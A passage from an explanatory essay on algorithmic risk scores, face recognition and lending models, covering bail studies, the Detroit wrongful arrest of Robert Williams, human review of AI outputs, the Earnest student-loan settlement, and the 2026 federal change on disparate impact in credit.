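Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem because New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each courtroom and shift, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 missed court, jailing all 100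 would leave 800 people free and 85 missed appearances, compared with the strict judge's 112. This comparison only uses outcomes for people who were actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess any of them.

The method can only simulate a lenient judge becoming stricter, so it cannot test a model that releases people whom even lenient judges jailed. The model behind the two headline figures would release such people, so the researchers filled in their missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. As with the pneumonia patients, these estimates will be wrong if judges jailed some of them for good reasons that are not in the file. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applies five ways of filling in such outcomes and warns that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

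Judges may also have aims other than prediction. A judge may knowingly release a 19-year-old with a high risk of missing court because jail seems too harsh for someone that age. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), Rambachan and Jens Ludwig, who also co-wrote the 2018 study, designed a test that allows for this. They looked for decisions that no private information and no attitude to characteristics such as a defendant's age or race could justify.

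To see roughly how the test works, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants whom a model rates as low risk. The lenient judge releases 90, and 9 of them miss court. If all 100 had been released, at most 19 would have missed court, counting all 10 who were jailed. The strict judge releases 70, and 7 miss court. If the same limit of 19 applies to this group, at most 12 of the 30 jailed defendants, or 40%, would have missed court. If the strict judge also releases high-risk defendants of the same age and race, and half of them miss court, this judge is releasing people who are more likely to miss court than the 30 low-risk defendants in jail.

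Among the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 20% made systematic mistakes of this kind. These judges tended to underreact to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The test is lenient, so some judges who passed it may be making mistakes as well. But it can wrongly fail a judge who cares about something the researchers left out, such as a defendant's family. New York changed its bail law considerably in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges now.

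So the evidence that some judges predict badly is fairly strong, but the 24.7% and 41.9% figures are best read as upper estimates. They are also estimates for a court in which the model decides. Rambachan and Ludwig call their own simulation, in which a model's recommendations are always followed, a "thought exercise" because in practice a judge would still make the decision.

### What judges did with the scores

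Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Its score was a short checklist, much simpler than the New York model. The law required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without bail unless they gave a reason not to.

In a 2018 study, law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The share of defendants who got out of jail rose much less, partly because many had been able to pay bail before the change. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose slightly.

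Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on the racial gap in detention after allowing for different trends across the state. But Alex Albright's 2019 study, which Criminal Legal News summarises, found that judges were more likely to reject a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. This gap could appear even if the score had equal error rates for both groups, because it arises after the judge receives the score.

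Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment after the state adopted the scores. In a 2019 version of the study, they reported that judges did respond, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but seemed to use the scores less over time.

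Age partly explains the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a score, but Virginia's judges were systematically more lenient with young defendants. This was not necessarily a mistake, because courts have long treated the young as less blameworthy, and a judge can understand a score and still reject it. Green also lists the Virginia research among several studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

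The Kentucky and Virginia studies both compare periods before and after a reform, so other changes may have affected the results. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids this problem. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Staff calculated the score in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports from preliminary data that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. It may have made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, widening an existing gap between the sexes. It did not substantially change racial differences.

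A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The judge required cash bail in 238 cases without seeing the score and in 243 cases with it, about a quarter of each group. Of these bail decisions, 89 (37%) went against the PSA's recommendation when the judge hadn't seen it, and 70 (29%) did when the judge had. The score may therefore have changed which defendants had to pay bail, although the number who had to pay was nearly the same.

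The recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. In 20.7% of the cases where the judge did not see the score, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge did not require it, while the reverse happened in about 9%. The researchers concluded that seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would have made the decisions worse.

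The New York and Wisconsin studies tested very different tools, which may explain why their results look opposite. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a complex model to several hundred thousand local cases. The PSA is a national checklist, and its recommendations depend partly on how cautious local officials want to be. The Wisconsin trial is one of very few real experiments on whether models can beat judges. It shows that a court can't assume its own score will do so, but it doesn't rule out that other models could.

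ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design group that worked on a new release score for New York City, interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defence lawyers about the old score. The group identified two risks: judges might not look at a score at all, or might read it and then disregard the recommendation.

### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

Judges often gave scores less weight than reformers had hoped, while detectives in Detroit gave face recognition results too much. Face recognition software uses a neural network to convert a face into a list of numbers, then ranks the photographs in a database by how close their numbers are to that list.

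In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The police had a blurred still from the shop's security video, in which a cap partly hid the thief's face. An examiner searched a state database with the still and, from the list of candidates, picked a driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. Such a search always ranks somebody first, even if the thief isn't in the database.

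A detective then put Williams's photo in a lineup with five others. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a security contractor viewed the lineup, and that she had not been at the shop and had only watched the video. The contractor chose Williams. The detective applied for an arrest warrant, and a magistrate approved it. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the ACLU's page on the lawsuit that followed, Williams alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the application. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home while his wife and young daughters watched. He spent the night in jail.

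An examiner, a contractor, a detective and a magistrate each had a chance to stop the arrest, but their only evidence was that Williams looked like the man in the video. The contractor's choice of Williams seemed to confirm the search result, although the contractor had only repeated the comparison by eye.

Even a real eyewitness adds little in this situation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group, explains that face recognition finds people who resemble the suspect, and the police then put one of those people directly in front of the witness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If detectives found the suspect through phone records, an innocent one would look no more like the criminal than the other five people in the lineup do. A witness who always picks someone would choose that innocent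 suspect one time in six. The value of a pick is:

chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one = 0.80 ÷ 0.167 = 4.8

The odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, or 20%, and rise to 4.8 to 4, or about 55%, when the witness picks the suspect. If face recognition found the suspect, an innocent one would be a lookalike, whom the witness might pick 70% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds by only 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or 1.14, and the chance of guilt rises from 20% to 22%. These numbers are invented, but a detective who treats the two lineups as equally strong evidence will badly overrate the second.

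The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls the result a "rigged lineup" and blames it for every wrongful face recognition arrest in Detroit. Michael Oliver, another man wrongfully arrested, also sued the city. The police told FOX 2 Detroit, in *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, that after the Williams case they had written a policy that required three people to sign off on each match and allowed officers to use it only as a tip. In February 2023, after a face recognition search and a photo lineup, Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

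Green cites similar evidence from London, where police officers checked the matches from a live face recognition system. They judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

### The rules Detroit accepted in 2024

White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The city also accepted detailed rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The table lists the main rules beside the steps that led to Williams's arrest.

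| Step | In the Williams case | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Theft from a shop | Only robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Image | A blurred still | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list anything that makes a result less reliable |
| Match | An examiner chose a licence photo | Two examiners and a supervisor must agree |
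| Lineup | A contractor who had seen only the video | Independent evidence must come first, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person |
| Warrant | The match and the lineup | More independent evidence, and approval from two commanding officers |

An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must run the lineup and show the photos one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that face recognition was used. Examiners also have to disclose how many other photos of the matched person are in the database, and when each was taken. If the software picked out an old photo of someone but not three newer ones, a defence lawyer could argue that the match was a coincidence.

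The requirement for independent evidence is the most important of these rules, because evidence such as phone location data or DNA can clear someone who happens to look like a thief. Approval by a second examiner and a supervisor adds less, since both look at the same two faces as the first examiner.

The department cannot weaken the rules for four years, and the court can enforce them until June 2028. An officer who breaks the face recognition policy can lose their job. The department also had 180 days to audit its cases going back to February 2017, and had to notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant that lacked independent evidence.

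That audit stops at August 2023, so it can show how much harm the old practice did but not whether the new rules work. To judge the new rules, the city's police oversight board has to rely mainly on the department's regular reports. The weekly report must include the number of searches, leads and confirmed violations, and the annual report must cover lawsuits and the number of cases in which the software helped. Neither has to include the number of leads that pointed to the wrong person, which the board would most need to judge how reliable the software is.

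The rules also apply only to Detroit's police. EFF found through a records request that roughly 580 agencies and sub-divisions have desktop access to SNAP, the Michigan photo system that Detroit searches. An agency elsewhere in the state could still take a match straight to a lineup unless its own policy forbids it.

### The case against relying on human review

Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that human review usually fails and that requiring it can do harm. Of the 41 policies in the survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click a button. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" review without defining it.

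According to Green, most research finds that people are bad at telling when software is wrong. They follow some bad advice and reject some good advice. Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies buy a model because they expect it to predict better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Human review does harm by reassuring legislators, who may approve a flawed score that only "informs" a judge even if they would never let it decide who goes to jail. Green's main example is the Loomis case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough to do that.

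Human review also shifts blame from the software to the people using it. After Williams's arrest, the companies behind the software blamed its users. Detroit's police chief said that face recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The work was sloppy, but Green points out that the same chief had decided to use the software and had admitted that, used alone, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

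Before an agency adopts a model, Green would require it to publish evidence that its staff can oversee the model, and then to get approval from the public or an elected body. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. Better review does not address objections to the surveillance itself, and it may make a ban harder to win. The Detroit settlement has that effect, since a department that follows careful rules is harder to criticise. People who object mainly to false arrests should still want those rules, because the rules would have stopped Williams's arrest at several points.

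### When reviewers do catch errors

Green's evidence is a convincing warning against assuming that review works, but reviewers sometimes do well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a score for each family. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores, and found that the staff overrode many of them. The screeners had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could see when a score did not fit the family. The contractor in the Williams case had no similar information to check the match against.

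Experiments support the idea that reviewers need their own knowledge. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped considerably but did not stop wrong suggestions from misleading many of them.

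In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits Green's point about the mismatch and suggests that an agency should measure how well its staff and the AI each perform alone before it decides who reviews whom.

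How an agency presents the output matters too. Explaining a model's reasoning can backfire, because people then trust the output more even when it is wrong. According to Green, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's has shown more promise. A judge could write down a decision based on the file, then open the score and reconsider only if the two disagreed. Some agencies also require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. That could discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier, so it suits a score that has already proved better than the staff's judgment.

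A two-minute hearing leaves little time for careful review. Reviewers also need the authority to reject what the software suggests. Judges have plenty of it, and Detroit's detectives were free to drop the lead on Williams, but authority does little good without independent evidence.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, which is especially hard in bail. A judge may hear about it if someone they released commits a crime, but they never find out that someone they jailed was harmless, because no one can see what that person would have done if released. The same gap makes bail models hard to test. This one-sided feedback pushes judges towards jailing more people, with or without a score. A court could partly correct this by using the records of its most lenient judges. In the invented example of the two judges and their low-risk defendants, the court could tell the strict judge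 that at least 18 of the 30 people in jail would have come back for trial.

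## A student lender's underwriting models

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, just as a bail judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company based in Oakland, California, over how it had chosen borrowers and priced their loans. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to change its practices. It denied the state's allegations, and no court ruled on them.

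Much of the harm alleged in the Massachusetts case against Earnest came from a list of points that people wrote by hand. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents the case as one about artificial intelligence. The agreement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated lending decisions, which includes the handwritten list.

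| Alleged fault | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A school's average default rate lowered some applicants' scores | An input and a weight that people chose |
| Automatic refusal of applicants without a green card | A written rule |
| Similar applicants got different outcomes | Staff overriding the scores |
| A later model repeated earlier decisions | Probably learned from past cases |
| Refused applicants got wrong or vague reasons | A drop-down menu, and a model that sometimes produced no reason |
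| No testing for disparate impact | Management |

### Hand-set weights and written rules

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015, using what the state calls a "scorecard model". Employees picked facts about applicants that they thought would predict default, and decided how many points each was worth. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates.

Until 2018, staff could also override the scores. Earnest's written policy required senior approval for this, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that underwriters decided for themselves. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers lead to high incomes. In internal messages, staff discussed one another's biases and worried that colleagues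 were misapplying the adjustments.

Before scoring applicants, Earnest used "knockout rules" to reject some automatically. Until June 30, 2023, one of these rules rejected everyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. A lender can have a legitimate interest in immigration status, since it may be harder to collect a debt from someone who leaves the country. The state objected that Earnest rejected these applicants without considering whether they could repay, which created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Anyone who read the rule could have seen what it did, so opacity does not explain why it lasted.

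### A school's default rate as an input

Until September 13, 2017, the refinancing scorecard included the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college. The rate is the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting to repay. According to the state, using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms. The agreement does not give the size of the gap.

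The figure describes other borrowers from the applicant's college, so two nurses with the same salary, savings and debts would get different scores if former students of one nurse's college defaulted more often. The rate also includes students who dropped out, while people who refinance have usually graduated and found work. It may still have some predictive value, but a lender that already knows an applicant's income and payment history needs it much less.

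An input like this can stand in for race even if nobody intends it to. In a simple fitted model that adds up weighted facts, the effect has a formula:

weight on the school's rate = the rate's own effect + (default gap between groups × how closely the rate tracks group membership)

Suppose that, within each racial group, each extra percentage point in a school's default rate goes with a 0.3-point higher risk that an applicant will default. Suppose also that members of group B default 5 points more often than members of group A from the same school, perhaps because their families have less money to help them, and that each extra point in the school's rate makes an applicant 10 percentage points more likely to belong to group B. A model without access to group membership will give the school's rate a weight of 0.3 + (5 × 0.1) = 0.8. More than half of that weight comes from the rate acting as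 a proxy for race, and it raises the predicted risk of everyone from a school with a high default rate, including applicants in group A.

Developers can correct this by including race when they fit the model and then giving every applicant the same value for race when they use it. That isolates the 0.3, but lenders are wary of using race at any stage because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law on discrimination in lending, forbids them to treat applicants differently by race. Earnest's staff had set the weight by hand, so there was no fitted weight to correct, and dropping the input was simpler.

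### A model built to copy earlier decisions

In 2019 Earnest began making new student loans as well as refinancing old ones. The state alleges that Earnest designed the model for these new loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The agreement does not describe the method, but the natural way is to train a model on past applications, with the lender's own decisions as the labels.

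A lender needs to predict whether an applicant will repay. A model trained on past decisions instead predicts whether Earnest's staff would have approved the applicant. Suppose the staff approved 80% of applicants from one college and 50% of equally reliable applicants from another. A model that copied them perfectly would keep that gap and score 100% when tested on held-out decisions. The underwriters' bias would also be harder to dispute, because it would now look like a statistical finding.

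Removing the default rate from the inputs might not have solved the problem. Decisions from before September 2017 still reflected it, and a new model could partly reconstruct it from other facts, such as school rank. The settlement therefore bans both the default rate and school rank from all of Earnest's models.

Lenders have a reason to copy old decisions, because a new product has no repayment history and defaults can take years to appear. But a lender could start with a simple, cautious score, or one based on repayment records for similar loans, and replace it as results come in. The records from similar loans would still leave out people whom lenders had refused.

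### Reasons for refusal

ECOA requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The applicant can then correct an error, improve their finances or recognise that the refusal may have been unlawful.

When Earnest's employees rejected an applicant manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that various versions of the menu left out some of the educational factors in Earnest's models, such as the default rate, school rank and type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. An applicant who had lost points for their college might therefore have been told that their income was too low, and tried to raise it before applying again.

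Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusing applications. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application without being able to see how that model had reached its result. This was a very weak form of human review because the employee had nothing to check the output against.

With a scorecard, the calculation is easy. The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. If people who barely passed averaged 40 points for income and 30 for payment history, and the applicant got 35 and 10, the main reason is payment history.

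Complex models do not award separate points for each factor, so lenders often use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among the people who produced it. Software starts with a typical applicant and replaces that person's facts with the real applicant's, one at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the score, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results:

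φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of facts, S is a set of facts that the software has already replaced, v(S) is the score after those replacements, and φᵢ is the credit or blame for fact i. Suppose that low income alone takes 10 points off the score, high debt alone takes off 10, and the two together take off 50. Whichever fact comes first takes off 10 points and the second takes off 40, so each gets the average, 25. A model with 30 inputs has about a billion possible sets, so software usually estimates φᵢ.

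### Why computed reasons can be unstable

The method gives unstable results when inputs are closely correlated. Suppose that, in a lender's records, credit card balances always rise and fall with the share of the credit limit used. A model can then put all the weight on one of these inputs or split it between them, and make the same predictions for real applicants either way. The table shows the points that one refused applicant loses under two such models.

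| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 40 | 20 |
| Share of credit limit used | 0 | 20 |
| Short credit history | 30 | 30 |
| Total points lost | 70 | 70 |

The main reason for refusal is the card balance under Model A and the short credit history under Model B. If the lender refits its model each year, the fitting procedure could switch from one to the other, and an applicant in the same position would get a different explanation despite having the same score.

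Another version of the calculation accounts for the correlation. It assigns 20 points to each of the two card facts under both models, so it is stable here. But it would list the share of the limit used as a reason even under Model A, which doesn't use that fact, and a notice must name factors that the lender actually used. It is better to group related inputs before calculating the reasons. "Card debt" then loses the applicant 40 points and ranks first under both models. Someone has to choose the groups, though, and a group that is too broad gives applicants little to act on.

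The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that its lending models are interpretable and for checking every reason on every notice. Rudin likewise argues for using models that people can understand from the start. This approach suits lending better than medical imaging because loan applications consist mostly of a few dozen named facts.

### Credit scores in European law

European courts have considered the same question under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a machine alone to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

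In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the facts behind the score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to say. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee routinely approve decisions based on the score. Green found this weakness in many policies on human review.

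A second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the same court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

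Telling applicants what would have changed the result is more useful to them than listing the model's weights. It can still mislead them when inputs change together, as when paying off a card also lowers the share of the credit limit in use. The European Union's AI Act lists most credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use.

### Testing and the search for a fairer model

The Earnest settlement sets out an unusually complete set of guardrails for one company. Under the agreement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest must:

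- test its lending models and knockout rules for fairness every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- keep an inventory of every model, including its training data, its settings, the dates it was in use and its test results
- set up an oversight team with a named chair, to whom anyone at the company can report concerns without retaliation
- store each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and, for approved loans, whether the person repaid

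The inventory may be the most valuable of these, because without it an investigator cannot identify which model refused an applicant in 2017 or test that model. Earnest must also report to the state every year for three years after its first compliance report. But the agreement does not set a maximum disparity or require Earnest to publish its results.

Testing for racial disparities is hard because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, except for mortgages. Lenders usually estimate it from an applicant's surname and address. These estimates are often wrong about individuals but can be good enough to detect a large difference between groups.

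If a test finds a disparity, the next step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. Disparate-impact law traditionally involves three questions: whether a practice falls harder on a protected group, whether it meets a legitimate business need, and whether the business could meet that need as well in a less harmful way. Developers can investigate the last question in practice for learned models, because many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy. They can remove or replace inputs, change the settings, or add a penalty for disparity to the loss, then compare the resulting models.

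In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and enough money for 600 loans. Model 1 uses the default rate of each applicant's college. Model 2 replaces it with the applicant's own debt payments as a share of income.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 350 (70%) | 330 (66%) |
| Approved from group B | 250 (50%) | 270 (54%) |
| Group B's approval rate ÷ group A's | 0.71 | 0.82 |
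| Expected defaults | 30 (5%) | 30 (5%) |

Model 2 narrows the gap at no cost to the lender. It also meets a common rule of thumb, borrowed from American employment guidelines, that the ratio should be at least 0.8. Neither model uses race as an input, and the lender needs race data only to compare the results.

Real choices between models are seldom this easy. If Model 2 produced 31 defaults instead of 30, the difference could be due to chance, and someone would have to decide whether the model still counted as equally good. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the online lending company Upstart for several years, reported in 2024 that it and Upstart had failed to agree on how to judge whether a slightly less accurate model was a realistic alternative. The student lender also has no repayment records for people it refused, so its estimate for the 20 extra group B borrowers may be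 poor.

Model 2 also refuses 20 more people from group A. Opponents of the 2026 rule described later told the government that credit is not a competition for a fixed number of places, which is true of a lender that can raise more money. In this example the number of loans is fixed, so some people lose loans they would have received under Model 1. Those people have a weak complaint if Model 1 had approved them because of where they went to college, but a much stronger one if the lender kept searching until the racial totals looked right and accepted a worse model as a result.

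### Bank guidance on model risk

American bank regulators have dealt with faulty models since well before the current interest in AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent and competent people challenge them, and compare their predictions with actual outcomes. Banks applied the guidance to models for everything from trading to credit scoring. The terms of Earnest's settlement closely resemble this approach, although Earnest is not a bank.

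On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explains the changes. The new guidance still covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, but the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

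The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and the OCC says the regulators plan to ask for public comment on them. It also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would not cover a rule like Earnest's refusal of applicants without green cards, and it might not cover a hand-weighted scorecard. This exclusion makes sense if the concern is mathematical error, but the Earnest case shows that simple rules can do as much harm as complicated models. The settlement is better on this point because it requires the same yearly fairness tests for both.

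### Evidence that learned models help borrowers

Traditional credit scores also exclude people, particularly those with short credit histories. In 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for most consumer lending rules, published results from Upstart, whose model used education and employment as well as ordinary credit data. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a more traditional model, and average interest rates for approved borrowers were 16% lower. Approvals rose for every racial and ethnic group Upstart tested.

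These figures came from Upstart's own comparison, and they depend on how good the traditional model was. They also show how hard it is to judge an input by itself. Education data can help a young graduate with almost no credit history, but can also penalise someone for the college they attended. Upstart agreed to the outside monitoring after a campaign group objected to its use of education data.

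*Predictably Unequal?* (2022), an independent study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, compared machine learning with simpler statistical models on American mortgage data. Machine learning predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit. The study attributes most of this difference to the models' greater flexibility in finding patterns, rather than to their inferring borrowers' race. A lender can therefore expand credit overall while widening a racial gap, which is a reason to measure both.

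Suspicions about a lending model can also be wrong. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021, it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. The bank assessed each person separately, and spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories.

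The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, since applicants had struggled to find out why they got their credit limits. Its finding is good evidence that Goldman Sachs treated men and women with similar credit records alike. It is weaker evidence on whether those records are a fair measure of how likely someone is to repay. A woman whose husband had always held the family's accounts in his name could have a short credit history and still be very likely to repay. The care-management score passed a similar check on cost.

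### The federal government drops disparate impact

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact under ECOA since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB reversed this in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Since July 21, the regulation has stated that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally or use a neutral-looking factor as a deliberate stand-in for race. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

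The CFPB's main reason is the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that also mention effects, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the 1977 regulation, had relied on congressional reports instead of the text. The CFPB also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to take race into account or to avoid useful new methods. America's Credit Unions agrees in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* that the old test discouraged innovative lending programmes.

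The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Congress passed ECOA three years after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in employment, and a 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Congress has since amended the Act several times without removing this effects test. Critics also point to the Act's section on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional, but the CFPB answers that intentional violations can involve different degrees of intent.

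The critics' best legal argument concerns another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Like ECOA, this part forbids lenders to discriminate and contains no phrase about effects, yet in 2015 the Supreme Court said it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that this part is close to language about effects and has an exemption that would be pointless without such claims. Both readings are plausible, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

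As policy, the change fits learned models badly. A fitting procedure has no intentions, and its developers may not know that an input stands in for race. If nobody at Earnest meant the school default rate to penalise Black applicants, the new regulation would not treat its use as discrimination, however large the gap. The change also gives lenders less incentive to look for such gaps. Several opponents of the rule said that intent is particularly hard to prove with AI lending models, and noted that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders using race to avoid liability.

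### What state and housing law still require

NCLC lists the duty to give accurate reasons for refusal among the parts of Regulation B that the rule does not change. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims. That law mostly doesn't cover student loans, car loans and credit cards, so borrowers who want to bring disparate-impact claims over them depend largely on state law.

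Massachusetts brought its case under its own Consumer Protection Act. It alleged that Earnest's use of the default rate broke that law both by violating ECOA and by being unfair and deceptive in itself. The new federal rule weakens only the first argument. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending.

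New Jersey went further in December 2025 with a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending and, according to state officials, automated decision tools. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. As Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that lenders could comply safely only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It also objects that a lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. This objection has some force if courts read the rule literally, because no lender can examine every possible model, though it can document a reasonable search.

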